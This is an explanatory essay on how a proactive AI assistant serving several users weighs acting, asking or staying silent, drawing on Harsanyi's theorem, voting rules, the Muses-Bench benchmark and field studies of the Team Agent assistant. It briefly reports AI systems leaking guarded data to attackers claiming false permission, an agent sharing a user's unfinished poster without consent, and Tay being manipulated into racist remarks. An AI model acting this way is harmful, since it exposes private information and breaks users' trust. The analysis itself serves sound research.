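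Suppose the lunch email goes to Ann and Bob, who share a calendar. The assistant estimates a probability of 0.9 that Ann wants the entry and 0.2 that Bob does. With the original lunch utilities, adding the entry instead of staying silent changes a person's expected utility by 1.5p − 0.8, where p is the probability that the person wants it. Ann therefore gains 0.55 and Bob loses 0.50. If a unit of utility counts the same for both, the total is +0.05, so adding the entry is slightly better than staying silent.

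A simpler method, comparing the average of the two probabilities (0.55) with the single-user threshold (0.53), gives the same answer here only because Ann and Bob have the same utilities. If Bob is concentrating on another task, his expected loss rises to 0.82 and the assistant should leave the calendar alone, although the average probability is still 0.55.

Asking also becomes less useful. The single-user utilities for asking were based on the assumption that the assistant would then do what the user wanted. If Ann says yes and Bob says no, the assistant has only confirmed that they disagree.

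Several users create a new decision problem only when they have to share an outcome, such as one calendar, one room temperature or one message in a group chat. If Ann and Bob had separate calendars, the assistant could add the lunch to hers and leave his alone.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, write the general problem as choosing the action a that maximizes

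Σ wᵢ × Uᵢ(a), subject to a ∈ F

Here Uᵢ(a) is the utility of the action to person i, and wᵢ is a weight of zero or more that someone sets in advance. F is the set of permitted actions. It excludes actions that satisfy a request at the expense of a conflicting one from someone with more authority, and actions that reveal private information to anyone the policy doesn't authorize. Like Tang and colleagues' ledger of permissions, these limits remove options before the assistant compares utilities. An unprompted assistant must also estimate what each person wants, so Uᵢ(a) becomes an expected utility based on that person's goal probability, p(Gᵢ|E).

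Adding has the practical advantage that the assistant never has to estimate how likely Ann and Bob are to want the same thing, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Under other rules, the decision can depend on that likelihood. Suppose a message will either help Ann by 3 and harm Bob by 1, or do the reverse, with equal probability. Each of them expects to gain 1. An assistant that protects whoever does worst will speak if it considers these expectations, but stay silent if it considers the outcomes, because one of them always loses 1.

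### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

The best-known argument for adding utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived the weighted sum from assumptions that don't mention adding. They concern prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives the argument three premises:

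1. The ranking of prospects as better or worse overall obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. Each person's own ranking of prospects obeys them too.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The axioms require a ranking to cover every pair of prospects and to be transitive, so that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Independence requires that mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two others does not change which is better. The last axiom, continuity, requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse.

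*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) proves the result using an example with two people and some fruit. The same proof works for any outcomes. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a scale from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best. On the overall scale, 0 means that both get their worst and 1 means that both get their best. Let w be the overall value of Ann getting her best while Bob gets his worst, and v the overall value of the reverse. Let x be the overall value of an outcome worth a to Ann and b to Bob.

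1. Compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives both people this outcome and tails gives both their worst. In the other, heads gives Ann her part of the outcome and Bob his worst, while tails gives Bob his part and Ann her worst. Each person has the same 50% chance of the same thing in both tosses, so by premise 3 the tosses are equally good overall.
2. For Ann, her part of the outcome is exactly as good as a gamble that gives her best with probability a and her worst otherwise. If Bob gets his worst either way, premise 3 makes these equally good overall, so the overall value of Ann's part alone is a × w. By the same reasoning, the value of Bob's part alone is b × v.
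3. By premise 1, the value of a coin toss is the average of its two results. One toss is worth x/2 and the other (aw + bv)/2. Since these are equal, x = aw + bv.

Critics have challenged the premises. Suppose an assistant must interrupt either Ann or Bob every morning, and the harm is the same for each. A weighted sum with equal weights gives the same score to always interrupting Ann and to tossing a coin, though the coin seems fairer. The economist Peter Diamond objected similarly in 1967 to imposing the independence axiom on a group's ranking. Greaves also notes that people who value equality for its own sake have reason to reject premise 3. In the case where someone always loses 1, premise 3 requires the assistant to speak because both people expect to gain, but an egalitarian may care more that they end up unequal.

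This objection is weaker for an assistant that makes many small decisions a day, because gains and losses will often even out, but stronger if the same person keeps losing. An assistant that maximizes the sum each time would not take the repetition into account unless its utilities included the unfairness.

The proof also assumes that outcomes can be recombined freely, so that Ann can get her part without Bob getting his. In a group chat this is often impossible, since both receive the same message. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reply that ethical theory can consider merely possible cases. Other proofs avoid the assumption, but then the weights may not be unique.

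### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem proves that weights exist, but someone has to supply them. The weight w is the overall value of giving Ann her best outcome at Bob's expense, which is the judgment the assistant needed in the first place. The utilities can't supply the weights, since Ann's and Bob's are on separate scales. Greaves concludes that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

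Harsanyi held that a rational and impartial decision-maker must act "as if he made quantitative interpersonal comparisons of utility" (quoted in Gustafsson and Kowalczyk). Philosophers have disagreed about whether the theorem assumes such comparisons or produces them, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk argue that it does neither. Harsanyi's remark still holds in practice for a designer, because an assistant that adds the lunch to a shared calendar treats Ann's gain as large enough to outweigh Bob's loss, even if no one specified how to compare the two.

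If people's well-being is comparable, a principle of impartiality can determine how much weight each person's well-being gets. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that if swapping Ann's and Bob's levels of well-being never makes an outcome better or worse, the sum must use the same scale for both. The assistant still has to work out those levels.

The economist Amartya Sen also pointed out that utilities derived from choices between gambles reflect attitudes to risk, so they may not measure well-being. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 and another with nothing have about 3.2. Total well-being is 10 in both cases, but the sum of utilities favours the equal split.

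Greaves replies that this dispute is largely about words, because "well-being" had no definite numerical scale before decision theory offered one. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defend Harsanyi differently in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. They start with an independent ranking of riskless options by total utility and prove that anyone who meets the theorem's conditions must use a weighted version of that total, though their result doesn't determine the weights.

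### Five rules and one message

Harsanyi's sum is one of several ways to combine people's utilities. Suppose that, compared with silence, a message is worth +5 to one person, +1 to a second and −4 to a third. The last column of the table shows the result of doubling all the third person's utilities.

| Rule | Reason | Decision | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, with equal weights | 5 + 1 − 4 = 2 | Speak | Stay silent (total −2) |
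| Majority | Two gain and one loses | Speak | Speak |
| Maximin (make the lowest value as high as possible) | Speaking gives a lowest value of −4, silence gives 0 | Stay silent | Stay silent |
| Veto | One person objects | Stay silent | Stay silent |
| Authority | The highest-ranked person decides | Depends who that is | No change |

Doubling the scale leaves the third person's choices and thresholds unchanged, but the sum now favours silence. The sum favours speaking only while the third person's weight is less than 1.5 times each other person's weight, and data about the third person alone cannot determine that weight.

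One way to avoid choosing is to score each person's options from 0 for their worst to 1 for their best. When the only options are speaking and silence, each person gives 1 to one and 0 to the other, so the sum becomes a majority vote. This scoring discards the information that made the sum attractive, which is that the first person gains five times as much as the second.

A majority vote would give the same result if the third person stood to lose 400. It can also fail to produce a winner when asking is an option:

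| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Act | Ask | Stay silent |
| Bob | Ask | Stay silent | Act |
| Carol | Stay silent | Act | Ask |

Two of the three users prefer acting to asking, two prefer asking to silence, and two prefer silence to acting. The group's ranking is circular, which violates the transitivity that Harsanyi's first premise requires.

Maximin and the veto agree in the main example because utilities are measured as changes from silence, so any loss rules out the message. The philosopher John Rawls applied maximin to how well off people are, which can give a different answer. If the three people start at 2, 3 and 10, the message takes them to 7, 4 and 6. The lowest level rises from 2 to 4, so maximin now favours sending the message, but the third person would still veto it.

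The effect of a veto also depends on which option is the default. If speaking were the default, the first person, who would lose 5 if the assistant stayed silent, could veto silence. Letting anyone block a message favours whoever benefits when the assistant does nothing, though designers may see it as neutral.

Ranking people by authority avoids comparing their utilities. But if lower-ranked people count only as tie-breakers, a one-in-a-million chance of a tiny benefit to the boss outweighs a certain and large benefit to everyone else. This rule violates continuity, so no set of weights can reproduce it. The same is true of a hard limit that always puts senior requests first.

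For routine messages with small stakes, an equally weighted sum seems a reasonable starting point, with vetoes only for specific harms such as revealing someone's private information. Yang and colleagues' formula allows this because it applies the limits first and then uses the sum to rank the remaining options. A limit that settles every conflict by seniority is much harder to justify.

### Why people might misreport what they want

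Maximizing a weighted sum of several users' payoffs gives them a reason to mislead the assistant. An assistance game is a model in which a machine tries to maximize a person's payoff without knowing at first what that payoff is. The person and the machine have the same objective, so the person has no reason to deceive it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people with different payoffs. The machine then maximizes a combination of these payoffs, such as their sum or minimum, while each person still tries to maximize their own.

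In the three-person example, the third person can stop the message by reporting a loss of 7 instead of 4. The first person can then get it sent after all by reporting a gain of 9 instead of 5. If each expects the other to exaggerate, the reports soon carry no information about their real gains and losses.

In 1973 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved a theorem that shows how hard the problem is to avoid. If a procedure involves no chance and gives everyone a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do, then either it has at most two possible outcomes or one person decides alone. A majority vote between speaking and silence has only two outcomes, so each user can safely vote for the one they prefer. If asking is added as a third option, a user may sometimes do better by voting according to what they expect others to do.

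Suppose three people vote on whether the assistant should act, ask or stay silent, with a random draw to settle ties. One voter gives silence a utility of 0.5, asking 0.45 and acting 0.05. If one of the others votes to ask and the other to act, an honest vote for silence creates a three-way tie, which gives the first voter an expected utility of about 0.33. A vote for asking makes asking win, for a utility of 0.45. When a voter's three utilities add up to 1, as they do here, voting dishonestly can help whenever the second choice has a utility above a third. A follow-up paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), shows that this is true of a third of all such sets of utilities.

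Both papers propose learning from actions that have consequences for the person who takes them. Suppose each voter also had to live with the option they voted for, and cared about this as much as the group's decision. By voting for asking, the voter above would gain about 0.12 from the group's decision and lose 0.05 from living with their own vote, so voting dishonestly would still benefit them. Someone with utilities of 0.6, 0.38 and 0.02 would gain about 0.05 and lose 0.22, so they would do better to vote honestly. Making voters live with their own votes reduces the share of utilities for which a dishonest vote can benefit the voter from a third to a ninth.

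The researchers also simulated two people who each demonstrated a route through a small grid, while a robot inferred a single set of preferences from both routes. When the two people wanted similar things, honest demonstrations were best. When the first person cared only about something the second didn't value at all, the second could do better with a misleading route. A computer could find that route quickly, so the difficulty of finding it wouldn't prevent cheating. In the follow-up's simulation, honesty became the better choice only when the second person cared more than 100 times as much about their own route as about the robot's.

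This condition is hard to meet for an assistant that observes a team for a week and then acts on its behalf for a year. The more often the assistant acts afterwards, the more a user can gain by misleading it at the start. Typing "I really need quiet" into a chat takes no effort, so it is weaker evidence than repeatedly muting notifications while working.

The follow-up paper gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn conversation from its users. Within 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks by sending it many extreme messages. Fickinger and colleagues argue that people would not have written such things from their work accounts. People do use workplace assistants from those accounts, and colleagues who must keep working together have further reasons to be honest. However, neither paper tested real people, so it is unknown how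 often users would exaggerate.

People's individual choices may not reveal what is best for the group, even when they choose honestly. Suppose Ann values acting at 0.6, asking at 0.4 and silence at 0, while Bob values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Asking has the highest total value, 0.8, but is neither person's first choice. An assistant that only sees what each person chooses for themselves would see Ann act and Bob stay silent, and would have no evidence that asking is better for the two of them together. It also has to learn each person's second choice and how close its value is to that of their first.

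### Testing assistants with several users

Most language models have no way to label several users separately. A chat model's input is a series of messages, each labelled as the developer's instructions, the user's words or the model's own replies. When several people share an assistant, the software usually labels all their messages as the user's and writes their names in the text.

The model learned from conversations in which all the user messages came from one person. Training typically rewards it for a single best response, without recording whom the response helped. If Ann asks for a calendar entry and Bob asks the model to leave the calendar alone, it may treat the two requests as one user changing their mind. A name inside a message doesn't prove who sent it, because another user could type the same name.

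Yang and colleagues tested 26 models in this format with a benchmark called Muses-Bench. It has three scenarios:

- **Conflicting instructions.** Between two and ten users give the assistant orders, and it must follow the higher-ranked person when they conflict. One score measures whether it picks the right orders and another whether it carries them out.
- **Access control.** The assistant guards information such as salaries or passwords. Some users may see it and others may not, and the unauthorized ones sometimes claim false permission or apply pressure. The benchmark scores privacy and service to authorized users separately.
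- **Meetings.** The assistant must find a time that suits every required participant. In half of the 216 cases, people reveal some of their constraints only when asked.

The table shows some of the scores out of 100.

| Model | Picks the right orders | Carries them out | Privacy | Serves authorized users | Schedules the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
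| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

GLM-5.3 had the highest average of the 26 models, 90.5, though newer models such as GPT-6 Astra were not included. Meetings were the hardest scenario, and success fell as groups grew. GPT-5.2 never leaked information, but it failed to fulfill about two in five requests from authorized users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fulfilled nearly all such requests but leaked much more. Several models also protected privacy less well as a conversation went on. For example, Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth.

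Yang and colleagues tested whether having several users caused the failures by rerunning parts of the benchmark on four models with only one person speaking. In the meeting scenario, a single organizer answered from everyone's calendars. Success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points, although the constraints were the same. The researchers conclude that the main difficulty is keeping track of separate people. This is the best evidence that multiple speakers are a problem in themselves, though the change also removed any negotiation between the simulated participants.

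The results for conflicting instructions are less clear. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all models follow instructions less accurately when users disagree. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 received only the top-ranked users' requests, its score on these cases fell from 73.6 to 66.5, and GPT-5.2's hardly changed. These two models may therefore have been less accurate because the cases with conflicts contained harder instructions. Two weaker models improved by 6 and 11 points in the same test.

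In the access-control scenario, the presence of other users changed how a model treated each person. GPT-5.2 served 99.5% of authorized users when they were the only ones speaking, but 60.3% in a group. It leaked information in 32% of episodes when alone with an attacker, and in none when authorized users were also present. Claude Sonnet 4.5 protected information better when alone with the attacker. A developer therefore can't predict how an assistant will behave in a group by testing it with one user at a time.

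Separate roles for each user might help, but the interfaces in the study didn't offer them. The researchers tried three ways of writing names in the text, but these made little difference to access control.

Yang and colleagues say Muses-Bench tests "compliance with explicit multi-principal policies, not general preference aggregation", so high scores do not show that a model can decide whose goals should count. The first scenario ranks users by authority, the second lists who may see what, and the third gives everyone equal weight once the required people can attend. Yang and colleagues stress that the authority ranking isn't a recommendation, because relying on seniority alone could reinforce existing power inequalities. They would base authority on things like task ownership, delegation and consent, and let users contest the assistant's decisions.

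Because the benchmark's users make requests, it also rarely tests the problem Horvitz started with, which is estimating whether someone who hasn't asked for help would want it.

### When nobody wants to be interrupted

In 2007, Horvitz suggested that mixed-initiative systems could use such estimates to save lives by listening to conversations between pilots and air-traffic controllers. If a system detected a dangerous misunderstanding, it would warn them or delay their plans. His example was the 1977 Tenerife disaster, in which two airliners collided on a foggy runway and 583 people died. The KLM crew had begun its take-off without clearance while the Pan Am plane was still on the runway, and the controller believed that the KLM plane was waiting.

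Nobody in that conversation wanted to be interrupted. The KLM captain thought the runway was clear, and the controller thought the captain was standing by. If G means "wants a warning now", p(G|E) is close to zero for both, so an assistant following the expected-utility rule would stay silent. But both needed a warning because they didn't know about the misunderstanding, which is also why they didn't want one.

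The rule works better if G describes the outcome people want, which here is a safe take-off. The assistant can be almost certain that everyone shares this goal, but it still has to estimate the probability that they have misunderstood each other and that a warning would help. Their interests then don't really conflict, and the sum, a majority and maximin would all favour a warning if the danger were clear.

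Rules that rely on what people say they want could still fail. A veto, or a ranking that put the captain first, would let the captain block the warning. Something close to this happened in the cockpit when the flight engineer asked whether the Pan Am plane was off the runway and the captain dismissed the doubt.

The 583 people who died also included many passengers, who took no part in the radio conversation. An assistant that considered only the speakers' goals would leave out most of the people at risk, so the principals in a decision can't always be limited to the people in the conversation.

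With stakes this high, even a small probability of danger justifies a warning. If preventing a collision is worth 100,000 times as much as avoiding a needless alert, a probability of about 0.001% is enough. But a system that warned at that threshold could be wrong almost every time, and crews would learn to ignore it or switch it off, as Shneiderman's operators did. A short question would be less disruptive than an alarm. Asking the crew to confirm take-off clearance takes a few seconds, and the answer may expose the mistake.

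In an everyday case, two colleagues agree to meet "after the call", but each has a different call in mind. Neither wants help, but both want to be in the same place at the same time, so a brief correction serves them both. The assistant is much less justified in stepping in when it has to guess what goal they share. If the colleagues have been vague because neither really wants to meet, clearing up the misunderstanding would help no one.

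## One message that everyone reads

Suppose the two colleagues who agreed to meet "after the call" both want to meet, but one means the two o'clock call and the other means the four o'clock one. The assistant has no conflict of goals to settle, but it still has to decide where to send the correction. If it privately tells each of them which call the other has in mind, each may switch to accommodate the other, and they will miss each other again. If it posts the correction in the team's chat, both see it, and each knows that the other has seen it. The correction is then common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

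But the other members of the chat have to read a message that doesn't help them. They also learn that the two are meeting, which one of the two might have preferred to keep private.

### The threshold rises with each bystander

The lunch example can show how much the extra readers matter. This extension is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from Horvitz. Suppose that only Ann might want some help, and that the assistant can give it only by posting in a group chat. Her utilities are the original ones, so she gains 0.7 from wanted help and loses 0.8 from unwanted help. Everyone else is a bystander who loses 0.1 by reading the message, whether or not Ann wanted it. If everyone's utilities are on one scale and count equally, posting instead of staying silent changes the total for n people by:

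1.5p − 0.8 − 0.1(n − 1)

The threshold probability is therefore:

p* = [0.8 + 0.1(n − 1)] / 1.5

Each bystander raises the threshold by about 0.07. The threshold is 0.53 for Ann alone, 0.73 in a group of four and 1.0 in a group of eight. In a group larger than eight, the assistant should not post even if it is certain that Ann wants the help, because her gain of 0.7 is smaller than the bystanders' combined loss.

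If all the members share the goal and have Ann's utilities, the threshold stays at 0.53 however many there are, because the gains and losses grow in proportion. An assistant therefore needs no more confidence to remind all 20 people in a project chat about a deadline that applies to them all than to remind one person. If only some members share the goal, the threshold depends on the ratio of bystanders to people who may want the help. When two people in a group of eight share the goal, the threshold is 0.73, the same as for one person in four.

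The loss of 0.1 is a guess, and real losses vary. In a very large channel, most members never open a given message. Longer messages take more of each reader's time. *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI teammates wrote nearly four times as many words as human teammates.

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes these drawbacks in a workplace. Developers at Google built Team Agent, an assistant that could join a team's chats, edit its documents and act without being asked. More than 20 teams at a large technology company used it over five months, and it produced over 11,000 of about 41,000 conversational turns. Researchers who had no part in building it then interviewed 17 users from 11 teams. They chose people with both good and bad opinions of it, so the interviews show what can happen but not how often.

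One interviewee said developers arrived one morning to find notifications about comments that Team Agent had left on documents. The agent had mistaken differences between successive versions for errors. The developers had to stop work to look, and "it stole time away from a lot of developers that morning." On another team, the agent tagged a vice president in 16 software bugs.

Having many readers can also make a message more valuable. In a channel with 1,500 members, Team Agent suggested that two people who were dominating the conversation move to a side thread. If 150 members would each spend ten seconds reading a message, moving it to the side thread saves them 25 minutes in total. The suggestion is also an interruption, but it can easily be worthwhile if it prevents several others.

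### Questions lose their advantage

For a single user, asking was the best option when the goal probability was between 0.27 and 0.80. In a group chat, the bystanders read the question, and if Ann says yes, they also read the help that follows. Compared with silence, asking now changes the total by:

0.75p − 0.2 − 0.1(n − 1)(1 + p)

| People in the chat | Threshold for posting if the assistant can't ask | Range in which asking is best |
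|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.27 to 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.46 to 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.67 | none |
| 4 | 0.73 | none |
| 8 | 1.00 | none |

With these numbers, one bystander halves the range in which asking is the best choice. A second removes that range entirely, so the assistant should either post the help or say nothing.

The result is stranger when the help itself is private, such as an entry in Ann's own calendar, because only a question in the group chat would then take the bystanders' time. Once the time of two or more bystanders is counted, asking is never the best choice, and the assistant should add the entry without asking whenever the probability is above 0.53, which is less considerate towards Ann.

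A question to the whole group can take even more time. If the assistant asks eight people whether anyone wants a summary and all eight reply in the chat, the question and replies have to be read 64 times in total. A poll would avoid most of that reading. Asking is still a good option when everyone has the same goal and uncertainty, because one person's answer can then serve them all.

### Sending the message privately

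An assistant that can message Ann alone has a fourth option. Suppose a private message lowers her utility by an extra 0.1 because she has to leave the group's discussion to read it. The assistant should then stay silent below 0.40, ask her privately between 0.40 and 0.80, and send the help privately above 0.80. These thresholds do not depend on the size of the group, so asking becomes worthwhile again.

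Some group assistants lack this option. The assistant in *GroupGPT* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) can take six actions: staying silent, offering emotional support, making a suggestion, correcting a fact, adding background knowledge, and adjusting the tone of the conversation. The last five all send a message to the group, so an assistant limited to these actions can correct Ann's mistake only in front of her colleagues.

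But a private message reaches only the people the assistant has picked, whereas a post in the group chat may help someone it didn't think of. Suppose a member who wants the information gains 0.7, and one who doesn't loses only 0.1 because the message isn't addressed to them. Posting is then worthwhile if more than one member in eight wants the information. One of Qadri and colleagues' interviewees benefited this way when a technical lead asked Team Agent to suggest a good design document. It found one that the interviewee had posted a month earlier and everyone had lost track of, and the lead approved it.

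The group also can't correct an error in a private message, and a colleague who doesn't know that Ann has her answer may spend ten minutes writing another. For the two colleagues trying to meet, a small shared conversation would be better than either a post to the whole team or two separate messages. Each would know what the other had read, and nobody else would have to read the conversation.

People may not want private messages either. Team Agent could start private conversations only with people on a list that each team configured, but one interviewee told Qadri and colleagues that they did not remember anyone on the team agreeing to this. One person was glad of a private message pointing out that their work had drifted from the team's plan, while another was "freaked" out when Team Agent privately criticized the tone of a colleague's sarcastic joke. These few cases only hint that people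 accept private corrections to their work more readily than private criticism of tone.

The recipient can also make a private message public. When an engineering lead told Team Agent in a team channel to stop talking, it replied privately that it would have preferred to get that feedback in private. The lead was impressed and showed the group a screenshot. This did no harm, but an assistant that puts sensitive information in a private message is relying on the recipient not to share it.

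### What a message gives away

In a group, an assistant can give correct, wanted and well-timed help and still do harm by revealing something to the wrong person. The single-user table includes the time a message can waste but not this harm, because only one person reads the message.

A Team Agent user had an unfinished poster in the team's shared folder. When someone in the chat asked how the poster was going, the user replied that it was looking good and they couldn't wait to show everyone. Team Agent then posted a link to it. The user told Qadri and colleagues, "I didn't want anyone to see it yet because it wasn't ready."

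The colleagues probably wanted to see the poster, so an estimate of their goals would have supported sharing it, but the loss fell on the owner. Suppose that three colleagues would each gain 0.3 from seeing the poster, that the owner would lose 2 if it was unfinished, and that the assistant puts the probability that it was unfinished at 30%. Posting the link has an expected total value of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, which is better than silence. Asking the owner privately would take 0.1 from the owner and give an expected total of 0.7 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.53, which is better still. Asking in the group chat would take everyone's time and put pressure on the owner to say yes.

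A list of who may open which file would not have prevented this, because the whole team could use the folder the poster was in. Muses-Bench's privacy scores, which count leaks to unauthorized people, would probably have missed it for the same reason. Qadri and colleagues conclude that access to information does not confer permission to share it. A permissions ledger like the one Tang and colleagues propose could record this difference, because it covers the purpose of an action as well as its object. However, someone would have to enter the difference for each file or ask at the time.

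Disclosure is also harder to reverse than most mistakes. Ann can delete an unwanted calendar entry, but she can't make her colleagues forget what they have read, so the argument for acting first and accepting corrections later doesn't apply. A question can disclose as much as an action. "Ann, shall I move the meeting because of your hospital appointment?" reveals the appointment whatever she answers.

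Team Agent's developers protected one-on-one conversations by preventing the assistant from using them in group chats. Users can easily understand this rule, but it also removed something they wanted. One interviewee compared the assistant to a program manager, whom people confide in so that the manager can act on the information in the group without repeating it. Team Agent couldn't do this. Even if it could, its actions might reveal the secret. If Ann tells an assistant that she is about to resign and it stops suggesting her for long projects, her colleagues may guess why.

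The right limit also depends on who is in the chat. One interviewee didn't want Team Agent to carry what it had learned in a chat of 20 people into one of 1,500, and another wanted it to know what the team's leaders had discussed without repeating it elsewhere. A third noted that even engineers sometimes couldn't tell which information they should share broadly. These difficulties can make the harm of a disclosure hard for an assistant to estimate, which is a further reason to let the person concerned veto it.

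GroupGPT offers a different kind of privacy protection. A small model detects personal details in messages and rewrites them before the system sends the conversation to a large model in the cloud. Shen and colleagues designed this step to keep users' personal details from reaching outside servers. The other members of the chat have already seen the original messages, and the step doesn't limit which facts from elsewhere the assistant may mention to them.

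### What frequent messages do to a group

Many small messages may also change how people treat one another. *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, a July 2026 paper by Nia Nixon of the University of California, Irvine, and colleagues, examined this in a randomized experiment with about 80 undergraduates. Graffius (2026) describes the experiment's design and limits in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*. Sixteen teams had two students and an AI, and seventeen had three students. Each team discussed a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue in an 18-minute text chat and received new information partway through.

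The AI talked more than anyone else on its teams, but its messages contained the least new information. Students on these teams responded to each other less than students on all-human teams did, and reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower status. The more the AI dominated the conversation, the less valued they felt. The differences appeared early in the session.

The AI teams also had one person fewer, so each student had only one human teammate who could respond, compared with two on the all-human teams. This makes the comparison hard to interpret. The researchers used per-student measures to reduce the problem, but a third set of teams, with two students and no AI, would have separated the effect of adding an AI from that of losing a person. An assistant in a workplace chat usually joins an existing group instead of replacing one of its members.

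The experiment also did not vary how much the AI talked, so the link between its dominance and students feeling less valued could run the other way. Students who felt uninvolved may have written less and left the AI more of the conversation. The AI was a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with a fixed personality and a limit of 50 tokens (a few dozen words) per message. Graffius accepts the findings for this setting but argues that they concern a talkative AI with little to contribute, not AI teammates in general. That seems right, and the result is still relevant to any assistant that comments too often.

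Other randomized studies offer some evidence that an AI changes how the people around it interact. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2026) reports two experiments in which exposure to an AI affected people's shared language, attention and social cohesion across different tasks and kinds of AI. In *Coordinating Minds*, undergraduates on all-human teams reported more mutual learning and more inclusive consideration of ideas than those who worked with an AI.

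The effect isn't always harmful. Cosmos' *Robotic feelings?* describes a study in which 51 groups of three people and a robot played 30 rounds of a railroad-building game. The researchers varied what the robot did after each round, from staying silent to making neutral remarks about the task. One of them, Traeger, concluded that robots "can help people communicate more effectively as a team". The content of the machine's remarks may therefore matter more than whether it speaks.

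In a follow-up study, *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) limited the AI to about 30% of the turns and watched for changes over time. 48 students in 17 teams worked with an AI teammate in weekly sessions of about ten minutes. On nine teams, it challenged ideas when the group agreed too quickly. On the other eight, it encouraged quiet members to contribute and acknowledged points the group had overlooked.

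Students found the supportive version less helpful in every session analyzed. But teams that used it rated their own collaboration lower than the other teams rated theirs at the start, and higher at the end. A message that draws one person into a discussion benefits that person, though the other members may find it useless, so asking everyone whether the assistant was helpful could miss its value.

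Nixon and colleagues included no all-human comparison, so they can't show that either version was better than having no AI. The collaboration score averaged three survey questions whose answers were only modestly consistent with each other. The researchers also changed both versions after the first session. They argue that the comparison is still fair because they changed both equally, but the changes may have suited one version better. The safest lesson is that a group's first reaction to an assistant may not last.

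A public message can also affect people's standing. In *The New Social Image* (2026), participants often saw a competent, proactive AI as boss-like and felt that it diminished the human team lead's role. The study did not compare public and private advice, but a lead could presumably accept a correction more easily without the rest of the team watching.

An audience can make even a polite offer awkward. Team Agent sometimes mistook a lively debate for a quarrel and suggested that the two people meet. One interviewee pointed out that this creates a social obligation, because each person then has to turn down a meeting with a colleague even though neither of them proposed it. They could easily have ignored the same offer in a private message.

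### When silence is not neutral

Despite these drawbacks of speaking in a group, silence may not be the safer choice, because its value depends on what the other members do when the assistant says nothing.

Somebody else may help. In the lunch example, silence was worth 0.3 to a person who wanted help, because they had to manage alone. If there is an even chance that a colleague will give equally good help, silence is worth 0.65. The threshold for helping one person then rises from 0.53 to 0.70, before counting what the bystanders lose.

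The assistant's message may also stop that colleague from helping. One interviewee described asking for help in a chat where Team Agent reacted to the thread without solving the problem. Colleagues assumed from its activity that someone was handling the problem, so they did nothing. The interviewee called this a "bystander effect", psychologists' term for people failing to help because others are present. As an invented example, suppose that colleagues normally solve such problems 60% of the time, but only 20% of the time once the assistant has replied, and that the reply itself works 30% of the time. If these chances are independent, the person's chance of getting the problem solved falls from 60% to 44%. The evidence for this effect is one person's account. An assistant could reduce the risk by making clear when it has not solved a problem.

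Team Agent's emoji reactions caused similar confusion. People on one team used emoji to show that they had seen a message or taken care of something, so they weren't sure what a reaction from the assistant meant. Even a reaction that takes almost no time to read may mislead everyone who sees it.

The opposite problem arises when members rely on the assistant to warn them. If they have stopped checking for a certain kind of mistake, a missed warning leaves them worse off than having no assistant. If the value of silence when a warning is needed drops from 0.3 to −1, the threshold for warning one person falls from 0.53 to 0.29. Silence that helps a team whose members answer each other's questions can therefore be dangerous in a team that leaves all the checking to the assistant.

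Members may also read silence as agreement. Suppose they think that a colleague's figure has a 90% chance of being right and that the assistant would point out 80% of errors. If it never objects to correct figures, its silence should make them 98% confident. If it actually catches only 20% of errors, they should be only 92% confident. The more often it has corrected people, the more readily they will take its silence as agreement. If it corrected Bob in front of everyone yesterday and says nothing about Ann's figure today, the group may conclude that Ann is right when the assistant didn't check.

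This argument is about how people could reasonably respond, and none of these studies measured whether group members actually treat an assistant's silence as agreement. An experiment could test this by showing the same false claim to groups with a silent assistant, an assistant that says it hasn't checked, or no assistant. Each member would then report how confident they are in the claim. Until someone runs that experiment, an assistant that checks only some kinds of claim should tell the group which ones when it joins. This takes one message and helps members better interpret its later silences.

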